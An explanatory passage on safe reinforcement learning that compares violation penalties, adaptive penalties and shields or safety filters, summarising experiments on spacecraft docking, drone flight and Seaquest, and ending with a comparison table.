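The second row shows why penalties and shields combine well. With the shield, the agent never receives the flagged route's extra return, so a very small penalty is enough. Without it, the penalty has to exceed 1.71. If the shield misses 10% of flagged actions and the agent is penalised only for those the shield blocks, the penalty p only has to exceed 0.19.

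### Experiments with filters and correction penalties

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to compare ways of using *run time assurance*, their term for a filter that overrides unsafe actions. The table shows average results per run for the two-dimensional docking task with PPO and the type of filter that worked best. Each group had ten agents, which were tested with the filter on and then off.

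| Training | Corrections, filter on | Violations, filter off | Successful dockings, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on violations, no filter | 1.0 | 1.1 | 68% |
| Filter, no penalty | 242 | 155 | 83% |
| Filter and penalty on corrections | 1.1 | 1.2 | 89% |
| Filter, only the replacement action recorded | 371 | 18 | 0% |

Agents trained with the filter alone relied on it to correct more than two thirds of their steps. A penalty on corrections almost eliminated this reliance, although the penalty was only 0.001 per step, compared with at least 0.1 for breaking the speed limit in the unfiltered group. When the program recorded only replacement actions, the agents needed correction on almost every step. Without the filter, they had only 18 violations because their runs lasted only 18 steps.

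The correction penalty didn't always prevent dependence. With another type of filter, agents trained with the penalty docked in 73% of runs with the filter on and 46% with it off. In the three-dimensional version of the task, removing the same filter made no clear difference. Within a group, some agents became dependent and others didn't, depending on the random starting point of training. Hamilton and colleagues didn't test larger correction penalties.

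The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm. SAC committed about 18 violations per run when trained with the penalty alone, and about 59 when trained with both the filter and the correction penalty, once the filter was off. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that SAC relies on trying unfamiliar actions, and the filter stops it from experiencing the unsafe ones. Overall, they found a plain penalty most effective, but they recommend the filter with a correction penalty when training itself has to be safe.

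Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested a task in which reward and safety conflicted. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that went slightly outside the permitted area. They filtered every action in training, subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the square of the filter's correction, and started each episode from a state in which the filter could keep the drone safe.

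With this combination, the drone broke a limit on 0.22% of training steps, because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it couldn't find a solution. Without the filter, the drone broke a limit on 82.8% of steps with no penalty and on 67.0% with the best of three violation penalties. The filter made each training step about five times slower, but the agent needed far fewer steps to learn. In the final tests with the filter on, there were no violations, and the best filtered agents scored 214 out of 250, against 210 for the best unfiltered ones.

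When the researchers switched the filter off, average scores fell from over 210 to 11 and 31 at correction-penalty weights of 0.1 and 1, respectively, but stayed at 211 at a weight of 10. A tiny penalty is enough in the two-route problem, but here the penalty depends on the square of the correction, so small corrections are barely penalised. The filter may also have been doing part of the flying, which would give the agent a reason to accept corrections. Every group of agents still had some violations without the filter, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it.

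A second experiment shows how much the filter depends on its model. The researchers trained agents for a real drone in a more realistic simulator, with random variation and noise. Filtered agents broke limits on between 2.7% and 11.9% of training steps, compared with 14.3% for agents with a violation penalty of 1 and 47.7% for agents with no penalty. The researchers treated the largest errors as outliers, so they set the filter's error bound at 0.0515 even though they had measured errors of up to 0.1267. That choice and the softened limits probably explain why the filter no longer prevented nearly all violations. On the real drone, the best filtered agent scored 316 out of 375 and the agent with a violation penalty of 1 scored 312, so the penalty did almost as well in this simpler task.

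### Shields that learn what is safe

Recent work tries to build shields without a complete model. In Goodall and Belardinelli's method, the agent learns one policy for the task and a backup policy only for avoiding violations. The shield allows an action proposed by the task policy if the risk of a violation would be small enough with the backup taking over immediately afterwards. Otherwise, the backup chooses the action.

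The designer sets a total risk, such as 5% per episode, and the shield divides it among the steps. Dividing it equally over 100 steps allows a risk of only 0.05% per step, which Goodall and Belardinelli say is usually too cautious. They therefore also try subtracting only each step's immediate risk from what remains of the total.

The method has three versions:

- **Exact.** The designer supplies the probabilities of every transition. The shield can then enforce the risk limit from the first episode.
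- **Model-based.** The agent estimates the probabilities from experience, and the guarantee begins only once it has enough data.
- **Model-free.** The agent estimates the risk directly, without a model. The guarantee applies once its estimates have converged.

The model-based guarantee requires a lot of data. The agent must visit every state-action pair a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent and ε′ is the permitted error. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, this product is 100 million. Some of these pairs are unsafe, so the agent would have to commit many violations before the guarantee applied. The shield may work well long before then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

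Goodall and Belardinelli also found that an agent can get stuck proposing unsafe actions if the shield wrongly allowed some early in training and they earned high rewards. They fix this by giving every rejected action a value of 0, as in the last row of the table on corrections. This assumes that rewards are never negative. If every allowed action has a negative value, the rejected action's 0 is the highest value, so the agent would keep proposing that action, although the shield would still block it.

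In small test environments, the method met its safety target in almost all cases, more reliably than rival methods. One exception was a media-streaming task, where the exact version was safe in 95.1% of episodes against a target of 96%, a gap that could be due to chance. In the video game Seaquest, a version using neural networks earned more reward than the other methods tested and had a low rate of violations. The safety guarantee in that case depends on how accurately the agent has learned to predict the game.

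### Choosing between them

A fixed penalty is the simplest choice when some violations in training are acceptable and the designer can find a penalty that works. An adaptive penalty is better when the designer knows what level of violations is acceptable but not what penalty will achieve it. Blocking is better when even one violation would be too many, provided that someone can predict which actions lead to one. Saunders and colleagues at first had a person do this, which requires no model but takes many hours of work.

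| Method | Knowledge required | Safety in training | Safety after training | Changes to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty on each flagged action | A flag and a large enough penalty | The agent learns from violations, so some must happen | Often far fewer violations, but no direct control over the rate | None |
| Adaptive penalty | A cost signal and an acceptable limit | Violations are common while λ is small, and the cost may swing around the limit later | Average cost near the limit if training settles, but individual violations remain | It must record costs separately and update λ |
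| Shield or safety filter | A safety rule, a safe replacement action and a good enough model of the environment | Can prevent violations from the start if the model and its error bound are right | Lasts only while the shield stays in place | None to block actions, but it needs a way to learn from corrections, such as a penalty |
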